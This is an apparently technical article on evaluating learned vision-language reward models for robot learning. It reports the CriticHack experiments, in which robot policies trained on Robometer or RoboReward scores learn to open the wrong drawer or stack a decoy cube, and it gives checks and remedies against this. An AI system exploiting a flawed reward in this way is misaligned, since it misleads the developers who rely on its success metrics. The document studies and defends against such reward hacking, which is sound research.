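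More context is probably one reason, since a model that sees the full video can recognise that a brief backward movement belongs to a successful grasp. But the answer format also differs. A pair query forces the model to choose between a rise and a fall, while a sequence query lets it give two observations the same score. The general-purpose models gave equal scores in 16% to 61% of transitions, which avoided false alarms but also missed real changes.

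A sequence query has an advantage for filtering recordings because the whole video is available and false alarms are rare. During a rollout, the later images don't exist yet. The developer could query the model again after each step with all the images so far, but the benchmark's figures would no longer apply directly because the model would have less context. The history panels in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* are a possible compromise between the two query styles.

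Developers should test a model with the same prompt, frame rate and answer format that they plan to use on the robot, because the setup can affect its score. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash's *macro-F1*, the average of its F1 scores for rises and falls, was 0.528 with shuffled frames as in GVL, 0.564 with ordered sequences and 0.621 with pairs.

### When the camera misses the outcome

A reward model can also fail because its camera doesn't show what happened. Annotators judged that 715 of the benchmark's videos show enough to assess the task, 374 show part of the evidence and 28 show too little. For 347 of the videos with reduced evidence, the benchmark also has a better view of the same execution. The task and the correct answer are the same in both videos, so comparing the model's results on them isolates the effect of the view.

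Macro-F1 was lower with the worse view for 24 of 26 evaluators. For the 8-billion-parameter version of RynnValue, it fell from 0.570 to 0.441. When a robot successfully put a bottle opener in a drawer, Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which didn't show the placement. A low score is the wrong way to express uncertainty here, because the learning algorithm would treat the success as a failure.

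As the researchers ran them, none of the 27 evaluators could indicate that the evidence was insufficient. The specialised models return a score for every query. The general-purpose models might be able to indicate that the visual evidence is inadequate, but the pair prompt explicitly offered no such option. Their results therefore show how they perform when a judgment is required, but not whether they could detect a missing view if prompted to.

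On 22 videos that showed no evidence of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still predicted a rise in 55% to 99% of pair queries. With sequence queries, their scores stayed almost constant. Almost constant scores are sensible when the camera shows nothing relevant, but the benchmark counts them as errors because the task was advancing out of view.

ProgressLM, which the benchmark didn't include, can answer "N/A" to indicate a mismatch with the demonstration rather than a poor view. A developer can test any model by covering the part of the image that shows the outcome. If the model still gives rising scores with high confidence, the system needs another camera or a separate check for missing evidence.

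Additional cameras help if the model can combine their views. On 205 clips with three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's falling F1 for pair queries rose from 0.348 with the main camera to 0.514 with all three. Querying all three together also worked better than taking a majority vote of the model's three single-camera answers. With sequence queries, however, a majority vote worked better than a joint query for all four general-purpose models in this comparison.

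### Comparing two versions of Robo-Dopamine

The benchmark includes earlier Robo-Dopamine models and preview versions of Robo-Dopamine 2.0. With one camera, the 8-billion-parameter model's VOC, which measures how well it orders frames from successful executions, rose from 0.389 in the earlier version to 0.605 in the preview. Its falling F1, which measures how well it detects lost progress, rose only from 0.211 to 0.226.

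For each query in this comparison, the preview received the observations to compare, the video's first frame and a blank image in place of the goal. Liang and colleagues list neither rollout history nor a reference panel among its inputs. The result therefore measures the new model's training without the context that helped in the repeated insertions, and doesn't test the main idea of *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*.

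The earlier model may also have been at a disadvantage. Its documentation shows three camera views and a real goal image, while the preview's documentation covers using one view and a blank goal. Part of the gain in VOC may come from a difference in how well the two models handle missing inputs. A fair test of the new design would run the preview on the same videos with and without panels.

The single-camera setup also copies one image into three slots meant for different cameras. Filling the slots with real views improved all four Robo-Dopamine models. On executions with three cameras, their macro-F1 rose by 0.072 to 0.101 and their falling F1 by 0.045 to 0.092. Over all the videos with additional cameras, the 4-billion-parameter preview's falling F1 rose from 0.242 to 0.316, which is higher than VLAC-Cut's 0.272 with one camera. Some of this gain comes from using the slots as intended,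 so the gain overstates the value of the extra views.

The extra cameras also made up for a poor main view. All four models did better with a reduced view in the first slot and two other cameras in the remaining slots than with a single good view. But changing which camera came first often changed the predicted direction, even with the same set of images. A developer should choose the camera order before testing and keep it for training.

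### How the developers' own tests compare

Developers' tests of their own reward models are often narrow. Lee and colleagues tested RoboReward on their own benchmark, RoboRewardBench, which contains 2,831 real-robot episodes, each graded from 1 to 5 on its final outcome. The 8-billion-parameter version of RoboReward had the lowest average error of 22 models, 0.665 grades, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691. RoboReward's error ranged from 0.10 on one source dataset to 1.39 on another, so the average is a poor predictor of its error on a new robot.

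Human annotators checked every grade in the test set and discarded those that didn't fit the video, but they could see GPT-5 mini's explanation while they decided. GPT-5 mini had also helped to create and check the artificial failures. This may have given it an advantage. Its error on the whole benchmark was much lower than that of Qwen3-VL 8B, an open general-purpose model (0.691 compared with 0.892), but slightly higher on the human-scored RoboArena rollouts (0.862 compared with 0.847).

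The automatic check also rejected examples in which important details weren't visible. This makes the grades more reliable, but the benchmark can't show how a model handles a hidden outcome. Each episode also gets only one grade, which can't show whether a model detects a fall when it happens.

Individual errors can be more informative than an average. Lee and colleagues describe three errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model trained for robotics. In one video, the gripper misses a drawer's handle and the drawer stays closed, but the model gives 5 out of 5. In another, the robot opens the drawer, but the model gives only 2. In the third, the robot has to put a toy monkey on a towel but still seems to be holding it above the towel at the end, and the model again gives 5.

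When the researchers prompted the model to describe the first video, it generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and the arm dragged the box. It apparently filled in what usually happens after a robot reaches for a handle. Prompting for a description is an easy way to find out whether a wrong grade comes from misreading the video or misinterpreting the instruction.

Lee and colleagues also found that offline accuracy predicted how well policies learned in simulation. They trained policies on three tasks with reward models of varying accuracy, and the correlation between accuracy and policy performance was 0.83. This supports testing a reward model before training a policy on it, but the reward models were mostly checkpoints of one model trained on data from the same simulator. The relationship may be weaker among models that make different kinds of mistakes from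 one another.

For Robometer, Liang and colleagues collected 976 test trajectories in scenes that none of the compared models had trained on. RRM-Bench-1K uses their definitions of VOC and Kendall's τ, which measures how well final scores rank executions, so results from the two test sets are easier to compare than most benchmark results.

| Model | VOC: Robometer's test | VOC: RRM-Bench-1K | τ: Robometer's test | τ: RRM-Bench-1K |
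|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer (4B) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward (4B) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0 (8B) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

All three models scored lower in the independent benchmark, but their order by how well they ranked executions stayed the same. The models' relative performance in the developers' ranking test therefore seems to carry over to other robots and tasks, even if the test overestimated their scores on these videos.

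The Robometer paper also tests failure detection on 100 executions, 70 of which failed, and reports an average F1 of 0.81 over seven tasks. This score isn't directly comparable with the model's falling F1 of 0.214, because the two tests count different events, which occur at different rates. An F1 score is hard to interpret without a baseline, such as a detector that calls every execution a failure. If F1 refers to the failed executions, that detector would score about 0.82 on a set with 70% failures.

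PRIMO-R1 shows a similar gap between tests. *From Passive Observer to Active Critic* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average progress error of 15.5 percentage points over four environments, the lowest of the models compared, and 67.0% accuracy on RoboFail, a test of failure detection. On RRM-Bench-1K, PRIMO-R1 had a VOC of 0.828 but an F1 of 0.154 for detecting falling progress, below the 0.178 of a predictor that always reports a fall. A model with good average progress estimates may still fail to detect lost progress.

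### Which uses the results support

The evidence is strongest for ranking and filtering complete executions. Liang and colleagues tested reward models on 28 tasks whose executions had different outcomes. The most complete execution received the highest final score in 85% of tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol using sequence queries and in 75% with Flora-Rewarder, compared with 44% for a random choice.

Filtering worked even better. When the researchers kept the 10% of executions with the highest final scores, all of Robometer's selections and 93% of RoboReward's were fully successful, compared with the 47% that a random selection would have contained. A laboratory could use such a model to choose recordings for imitation learning, even if the model misses most temporary setbacks.

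Not every reward model does well in these tests. The Robo-Dopamine 2.0 previews scored only 50% in the filtering test, which is about chance, and VLAC-8B scored 40%. TOPReward, which uses a general-purpose model's probability that the task is complete, identified the most complete execution in only 38% of tasks. A developer therefore has to test the particular model, preferably on executions of the intended task.

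The results don't yet support using these scores as a dense reward, which has to be accurate at individual steps. The specialised models miss many falls and often penalise useful movements. Potential-based shaping can cancel some errors over a whole episode, but it can't supply the missing signal when a robot puts an object in the wrong place. GPT-6.1 Sol had the best result for detecting falls, 0.514, but it is a large general-purpose model and needed three cameras.

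A policy may still learn from an imperfect reward, especially if it also receives a reliable success signal, so a poor falling F1 doesn't prove that training will fail. But a good score on a general benchmark isn't enough reason to begin training, because the starting policy may make mistakes that differ from those in the test videos.

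## Training a policy on an imperfect reward

Test videos contain a fixed mixture of successes and failures, but the mixture a policy produces changes during training, because reinforcement learning makes behaviours with above-average reward more frequent. A reward model may overrate only one kind of failure, which may be too rare in the test videos to affect the model's accuracy much. That failure can become common once a policy trains on the model's scores.

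### How a rare mistake spreads

Suppose a robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At the start of training it succeeds in 20% of rollouts, opens the wrong drawer in 10% and fails in some other way in 70%. The reward model gives these outcomes scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. It ranks every success above every failure, so it would get a perfect result in a ranking test. The average score is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.39

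A simple training step multiplies the share p of each outcome by one plus the difference between its score r and the average r̄:

p′ = p × (1 + r − r̄)

The table compares this step with the same step on a true reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Outcome | Share before | Learned score | Share after a step on the learned score | Share after a step on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
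| Success | 20% | 0.9 | 30.2% | 36% |
| Wrong drawer | 10% | 0.7 | 13.1% | 8% |
| Other failure | 70% | 0.2 | 56.7% | 56% |

The success rate rises in both cases, so a developer who tracked only that would notice nothing wrong. With the learned score, the policy also chooses the wrong drawer more often, because most of the other rollouts are failures that score only 0.2.

Many algorithms limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. They subtract a penalty of β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution of rollouts differs from the old one. If all rollouts with the same outcome have the same score, the best mixture under this penalty is

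p_β(outcome) ∝ p₀(outcome) × e^(r/β)

where p₀ is the initial share. A smaller β allows a larger change. In the drawer example, the wrong drawer's share rises to 15% at β = 0.5, peaks at 16%, and falls to 6% at β = 0.1, by which point 93% of rollouts succeed. It starts to fall once the average score passes 0.7. Robot training is slow and may stop long before then. If the wrong drawer scored higher than a success, its share would keep growing and eventually displace the successes too.

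### Why a low average error is no guarantee

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) measure the damage from an imperfect reward as *regret*, the true return that the robot loses by following the trained policy instead of the best one. If every combination of state and action has some probability of appearing in the data, a small enough average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. The less likely the rarest combination is, the smaller that error has to be. For any fixed error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. They also show that similar problems remain when the algorithm penalises distance from the initial policy.

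A simple bound explains why coverage matters. Let ε be the model's average error on the test data, and let C be the largest factor by which a policy produces any situation more often than the test data do. Then

average error on the policy's rollouts ≤ C × ε

For example, suppose 1% of the test videos show the wrong drawer, and the model overrates these by 0.8 but scores all others correctly. Its average error is 0.008. If a policy learns to open the wrong drawer in half of its rollouts, C is 50 and the average error becomes 0.4. If the test videos never show the wrong drawer, the bound places no limit on the policy's average error.

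No robot dataset covers every possible situation, so the guarantee rarely applies in practice. Without the guarantee, high regret is possible but not certain, and experiments are needed to show whether it occurs with real reward models.

### The CriticHack experiments

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on learned rewards and used the simulator to record what the robot actually did. In their main task, the robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open. A rollout counts as a *wrong-object failure* if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further open and doesn't complete the task.

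The robot used a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a short series of movements. Each training run adjusted this network with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, over 40 rounds of 126 rollouts. Robometer received eight frames from each rollout, and its estimated probability of success at the last frame was the only reward.

The control runs used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of rollouts. Their reward came from the simulator and measured how far the middle drawer had opened, as a fraction of the required distance. The table shows the changes from the starting policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test rollouts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

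| Reward | Training runs | Success (points) | Wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |

After training on Robometer's score, the robot opened the wrong drawer almost as often as it succeeded. Both outcomes became more common in all five runs. The 1.6-point rise in the control runs could be due to chance, but the 9.2-point gap between the two rewards is unlikely to be. Three more runs with each reward also showed a gap.

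Robometer's published recipe gives the robot a penalty at every step, adds the predicted progress to the reward, and ends the rollout when the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a related set of drawer rollouts, this threshold ended 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also ended the failures about 60 steps earlier on average, so the robot received fewer step penalties for them.

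The researchers repeated the experiment with a starting policy that had already trained on learned rewards. Training on Robometer's score again raised both success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-object failures (by 3.8 points). Over five runs, 302 rollouts that had previously failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong object became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures. As in the worked example, both outcomes mainly replaced failures with low scores.

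### Why ordinary checks missed the problem

Before training, Robometer seemed to separate successes from failures well. A randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure with a probability of 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, the probability was 0.539, barely better than guessing. But these made up only 17% of the failures, and against the rest it was 0.914:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85

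Luo and colleagues also rescored the same recordings with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", average scores fell below 0.02. With "open the top drawer", rollouts that had opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those that had opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently recognised that the task was to open a drawer, but not which drawer the instruction named.

### Predicting exploitation before training

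The worked example suggests a test that needs only the starting policy. Luo and colleagues give it four steps:

1. Run the starting policy on the evaluation scenes.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Predict exploitation if wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the rollouts they compete with.

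In the drawer task, a policy can produce a wrong-object failure in place of any other rollout. Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 across all rollouts, so under the rule we would expect a policy trained on this reward to exploit it by favoring wrong-object failures.

In a second task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The starting policy mostly chose a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so training could shift its choice from one position to the other. The relevant comparison is therefore narrower, between stacking the decoy and stacking the correct cube. When the decoy was almost the same red, Robometer gave higher scores to stacking the cube from the second position, whichever cube it was.

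The researchers fixed their predictions for three arrangements before training:

- With the near-red decoy in the second position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and correct stacks 0.55, so the rule predicted exploitation. Training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69% of rollouts. Training on the simulator's success signal eliminated them.
- With the two cubes swapped, the rule predicted no exploitation. Wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.
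- With the decoy in the second position again, but sometimes blue and sometimes near-red, the rule also predicted no exploitation. Robometer gave the blue decoy low scores, and the policy made the same choice of position for both colours. Wrong-object stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

In the last two arrangements, success rose to at least 84%, so whether Robometer was a useful or harmful reward depended on where the cubes were.

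In nine comparisons across the two tasks, the rule correctly predicted exploitation five times and no exploitation four times. The researchers made seven of these predictions before training. The check used between 120 and 512 rollouts, while a single training run took 5,040. However, the check can only assess mistakes that the starting policy already makes and that someone has labeled separately.

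The rule is exact for small changes under the KL penalty, but stronger training can have a different effect. In another set of experiments, the algorithm could choose only among 24 fixed noise inputs for the policy. In one of these runs, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 of 64 rollouts. Successes fell from 12 to 4, so the problem would have been visible in the success rate.

### The same policies on a physical robot

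Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies, without further training, on a Franka arm in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials. This rate was 24.2% of 120 trials for the policies from three Robometer runs and 10.0% for those from three control runs. The 95% interval for this 14.2-point gap is about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the gap is clearer than its size. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's signal.

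In videos of the starting policy's real trials, Robometer's reward averaged 0.59 for failures involving the wrong object and only 0.34 for successes. Training directly on the robot with this reward might therefore have been riskier than training in simulation, though the researchers didn't try it.

These experiments don't show how common such exploitation is. Both tasks placed a distractor object within reach, and the starting policies already chose it in 14% to 20% of simulated rollouts. Each policy also handled only one task, unlike a general VLA policy, which follows many instructions.

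### Where learned rewards have helped

Learned rewards can still greatly improve a policy. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward-8B to train a WidowX arm on two tasks in scenes new to the reward model. Each training run lasted 6,000 steps, with at most 70 per rollout, and the reward model scored each rollout once, at its end. The table shows success rates over 20 trials.

| Reward | Put the toy monkey on the towel | Open the drawer |
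|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward-8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judgment of success | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward-8B produced most of the improvement that human judgments did, without a person scoring each rollout. With 20 trials, even the gap between 50% and 75% could be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear in about one in five such evaluations if the two policies were equally good.

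In simulation, Lee and colleagues also compared three kinds of learned reward, with three training runs for each. A five-level progress score and a continuous one worked almost as well as the simulator's true reward. A yes-or-no success score did noticeably worse, possibly because any error makes the whole reward wrong, while a wrong progress score is often off by only one level.

Liang and colleagues report that policies trained with Robometer succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as the best alternative in each of their applications, which include reinforcement learning on live and recorded rollouts and selecting data for imitation. In an independent clothes-folding test by Yang and colleagues, however, Robometer's reward did little better than one based only on success.

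These results are compatible with CriticHack, where both reward models also raised the success rate. A success rate doesn't show what happened in the failed rollouts. The WidowX arm still failed half of its attempts to move the monkey, and those failures could include more of one kind of mistake than before.

### The RoboTwin comparison

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* compares dense rewards in more detail. The researchers trained VLA policies on three tasks in the RoboTwin 2.0 simulator under five conditions, four of which added shaping to the simulator's success reward. "Failure training" again means the reward model was also trained on edited images.

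| Reward | Epochs | Place cup | Container on plate | Hand over block | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 1,000 | 94.2% | 95.0% | 68.2% | 85.8% |
| + static pairs | 300 | 77.5% | 82.1% | 57.0% | 72.2% |
| + rollout history | 300 | 79.5% | 88.6% | 57.1% | 75.1% |
| + failure training | 300 | 85.2% | 89.5% | 67.1% | 80.6% |
| + both | 300 | 96.2% | 94.6% | 69.7% | 86.8% |

The full model matched the success-only reward in less than a third of the training time. Failure training contributed most of the improvement over static pairs, adding 8.4 points without history and 11.7 with it. History added less, with or without failure training, although it had mattered more in the repeated insertions.

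The comparison lacks a result after 300 epochs for a policy trained only on success. That policy might already have reached 72% by then, so the table can't show how much the dense rewards sped up learning or whether the static pairs helped.

With one training run per condition and task, the smaller gaps are uncertain. The researchers tested each policy on 128 rollouts every 20 epochs but don't explain how they combined the results. The figures may be averages over several tests, since 94.2%, for example, isn't a whole number of successes out of 128.

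The paper's supplement indicates that the edited images included RoboTwin scenes, but its main text does not. If the supplement is right, part of the advantage of failure training might come from having trained on images from the simulator rather than from a better ability to recognize failure.

### Counting failures by type

A developer can detect exploitation of the reward model by labelling the policy's failures at regular intervals during training. The labels must come from a person, a sensor or a simulator, because the reward model's scores don't show where the model is wrong. The first evaluation of the CriticHack policies, after 10 of the 40 rounds, showed small average increases in both successes and wrong-object failures.

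Such a change is easy to miss in a small sample. In an earlier hardware test by Luo and colleagues, wrong-object failures rose from 9 to 15 out of 40 trials, which could be chance. The difference was clear in the later test because it had 120 trials per reward and several training runs.

Successes also need checking, because a robot that opens the upper drawer along with the middle one still counts as successful. Across all eight Robometer runs from the first starting policy, success rose by about 10 points, but roughly half of this increase came from rollouts in which the robot also opened the upper drawer. With the simulator's signal, about a quarter of the increase came from such rollouts.

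### Keeping a true success signal

The control runs show that an accurate success signal can prevent the problem, but someone has to supply it. Luo and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier on 384 rollouts labelled by the simulator. When the classifier was the only reward, training from the second starting policy raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave almost the same result (+15.5 points), so adding Robometer had no measurable benefit.

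When a developer adds a learned score to a true success reward, training can still reinforce a failure if the success reward is too small. In the worked example, adding a reward of 1 for success raises the average from 0.39 to 0.59. The wrong drawer still scores above average, at 0.7, so it still becomes more frequent. The success reward has to exceed 1.55 to prevent this. If the robot succeeded in only 2% of rollouts and failed in other ways in 88%, the success reward would have to exceed about 22, because so few rollouts would earn it.

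Potential-based shaping avoids this problem over a complete rollout, provided that its conditions hold.

### Limiting drift from the initial policy

A penalty for moving away from the initial policy slows exploitation but doesn't reverse it. In the worked example, even a very large β leaves the wrong drawer's share slightly above 10%. The runs from the second starting policy show the same pattern, with wrong-object failures up by 0.7 points after 10 rounds, 2.0 after 20 and 3.8 after 40. Success rose by 1.1, 3.1 and 8.4 points at the same stages, so stopping after 20 rounds would have lost most of the gain.

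A policy's distance from its starting point isn't a useful warning sign. Runs from the first starting policy ended at nearly the same distance from it whether they were trained with Robometer or the simulator's signal. Limiting this distance is more useful when failures score highest, because the limit can stop training before failures replace successes.

### Removing the misleading evidence

In simulation, a developer can change the images that the reward model receives. After each rollout, Luo and colleagues returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, rendered the frames again and scored them with Robometer. If the instruction didn't name the upper drawer, a robot that had opened only that drawer then appeared to have opened nothing.

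With this reward, success in the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures rose by only 1.9 points, about the same as with the simulator's signal. In the cube arrangement that had led to exploitation, wrong-object stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the new policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies.

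Rendering the frames again without moving the objects back didn't help. Neither did withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre. Almost every successful rollout had nudged another drawer, and this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 of 512.

The method requires a list of the task's objects and a simulator that can restore its earlier states. It could also hide damage. If the robot knocked over a glass that the instruction didn't mention, the new images would show the glass upright.

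### Retraining the reward model on new failures

Another remedy is to label the policy's latest mistakes and add them to the reward model's training data. The evidence for this is indirect. The classifier in CriticHack worked well, and three quarters of its training rollouts came from a development policy and other policies trained from that policy, some of them on learned rewards. But the researchers kept the classifier fixed during the reported runs, so they didn't test repeated retraining.

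The kind of failure in the new data probably matters more than the number of examples. RoboReward trains on videos with changed instructions, yet in the drawer task RoboReward-8B gave both successes and wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95. Luo and colleagues recommend training examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. The developer also has to repeat the checks after each update.

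### Relabelling failures in hindsight

A rollout that fails at its instruction may still succeed at a different one. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe what the robot achieved in a failed rollout and turns the description into a new instruction. The policy then trains on this task. A separate query to the model checks whether rollouts complete it, and "unsure" is an allowed answer. Because of this check, a new instruction that doesn't match the robot's behaviour should earn little or no reward.

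The paper reports better results than with learned progress rewards, which measure progress only on the original instruction. In the drawer example, opening the upper drawer would become practice for "open the upper drawer" instead of earning credit for the middle one. This relabelling needs a policy that responds to instructions, unlike the single-task policies in CriticHack, and a vision-language model that identifies the right drawer. A model with Robometer's weakness could mislabel the behaviour and teach the policy to confuse the two drawers.

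### Letting a person intervene

A human operator can stop the robot as it reaches for the wrong drawer and demonstrate the right movement. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses these demonstrations to train a network that corrects the original policy's actions, and it also changes the reward each time the operator intervenes. Both uses of the interventions made training more efficient.

*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, 2026) instead uses an operator's corrections to limit exploration. The original policy stays fixed, and the corrections determine when a second network may adjust its movements and in which directions. On three precision tasks with a real robot, average success rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. The corrections restrict the mistakes the robot can explore, but the task reward still has to be right, because the second network uses it to choose the final adjustment rather than simply copying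 the operator.

Neither system provides evidence that interventions can compensate for a misleading visual reward. The repeated insertions in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* don't provide it either, because every condition included an operator's corrections. Interventions can also hide exploitation of the reward, because a mistake that the operator prevents isn't counted as a failure. Developers should therefore record the reason for each intervention and test the finished policy without an operator.
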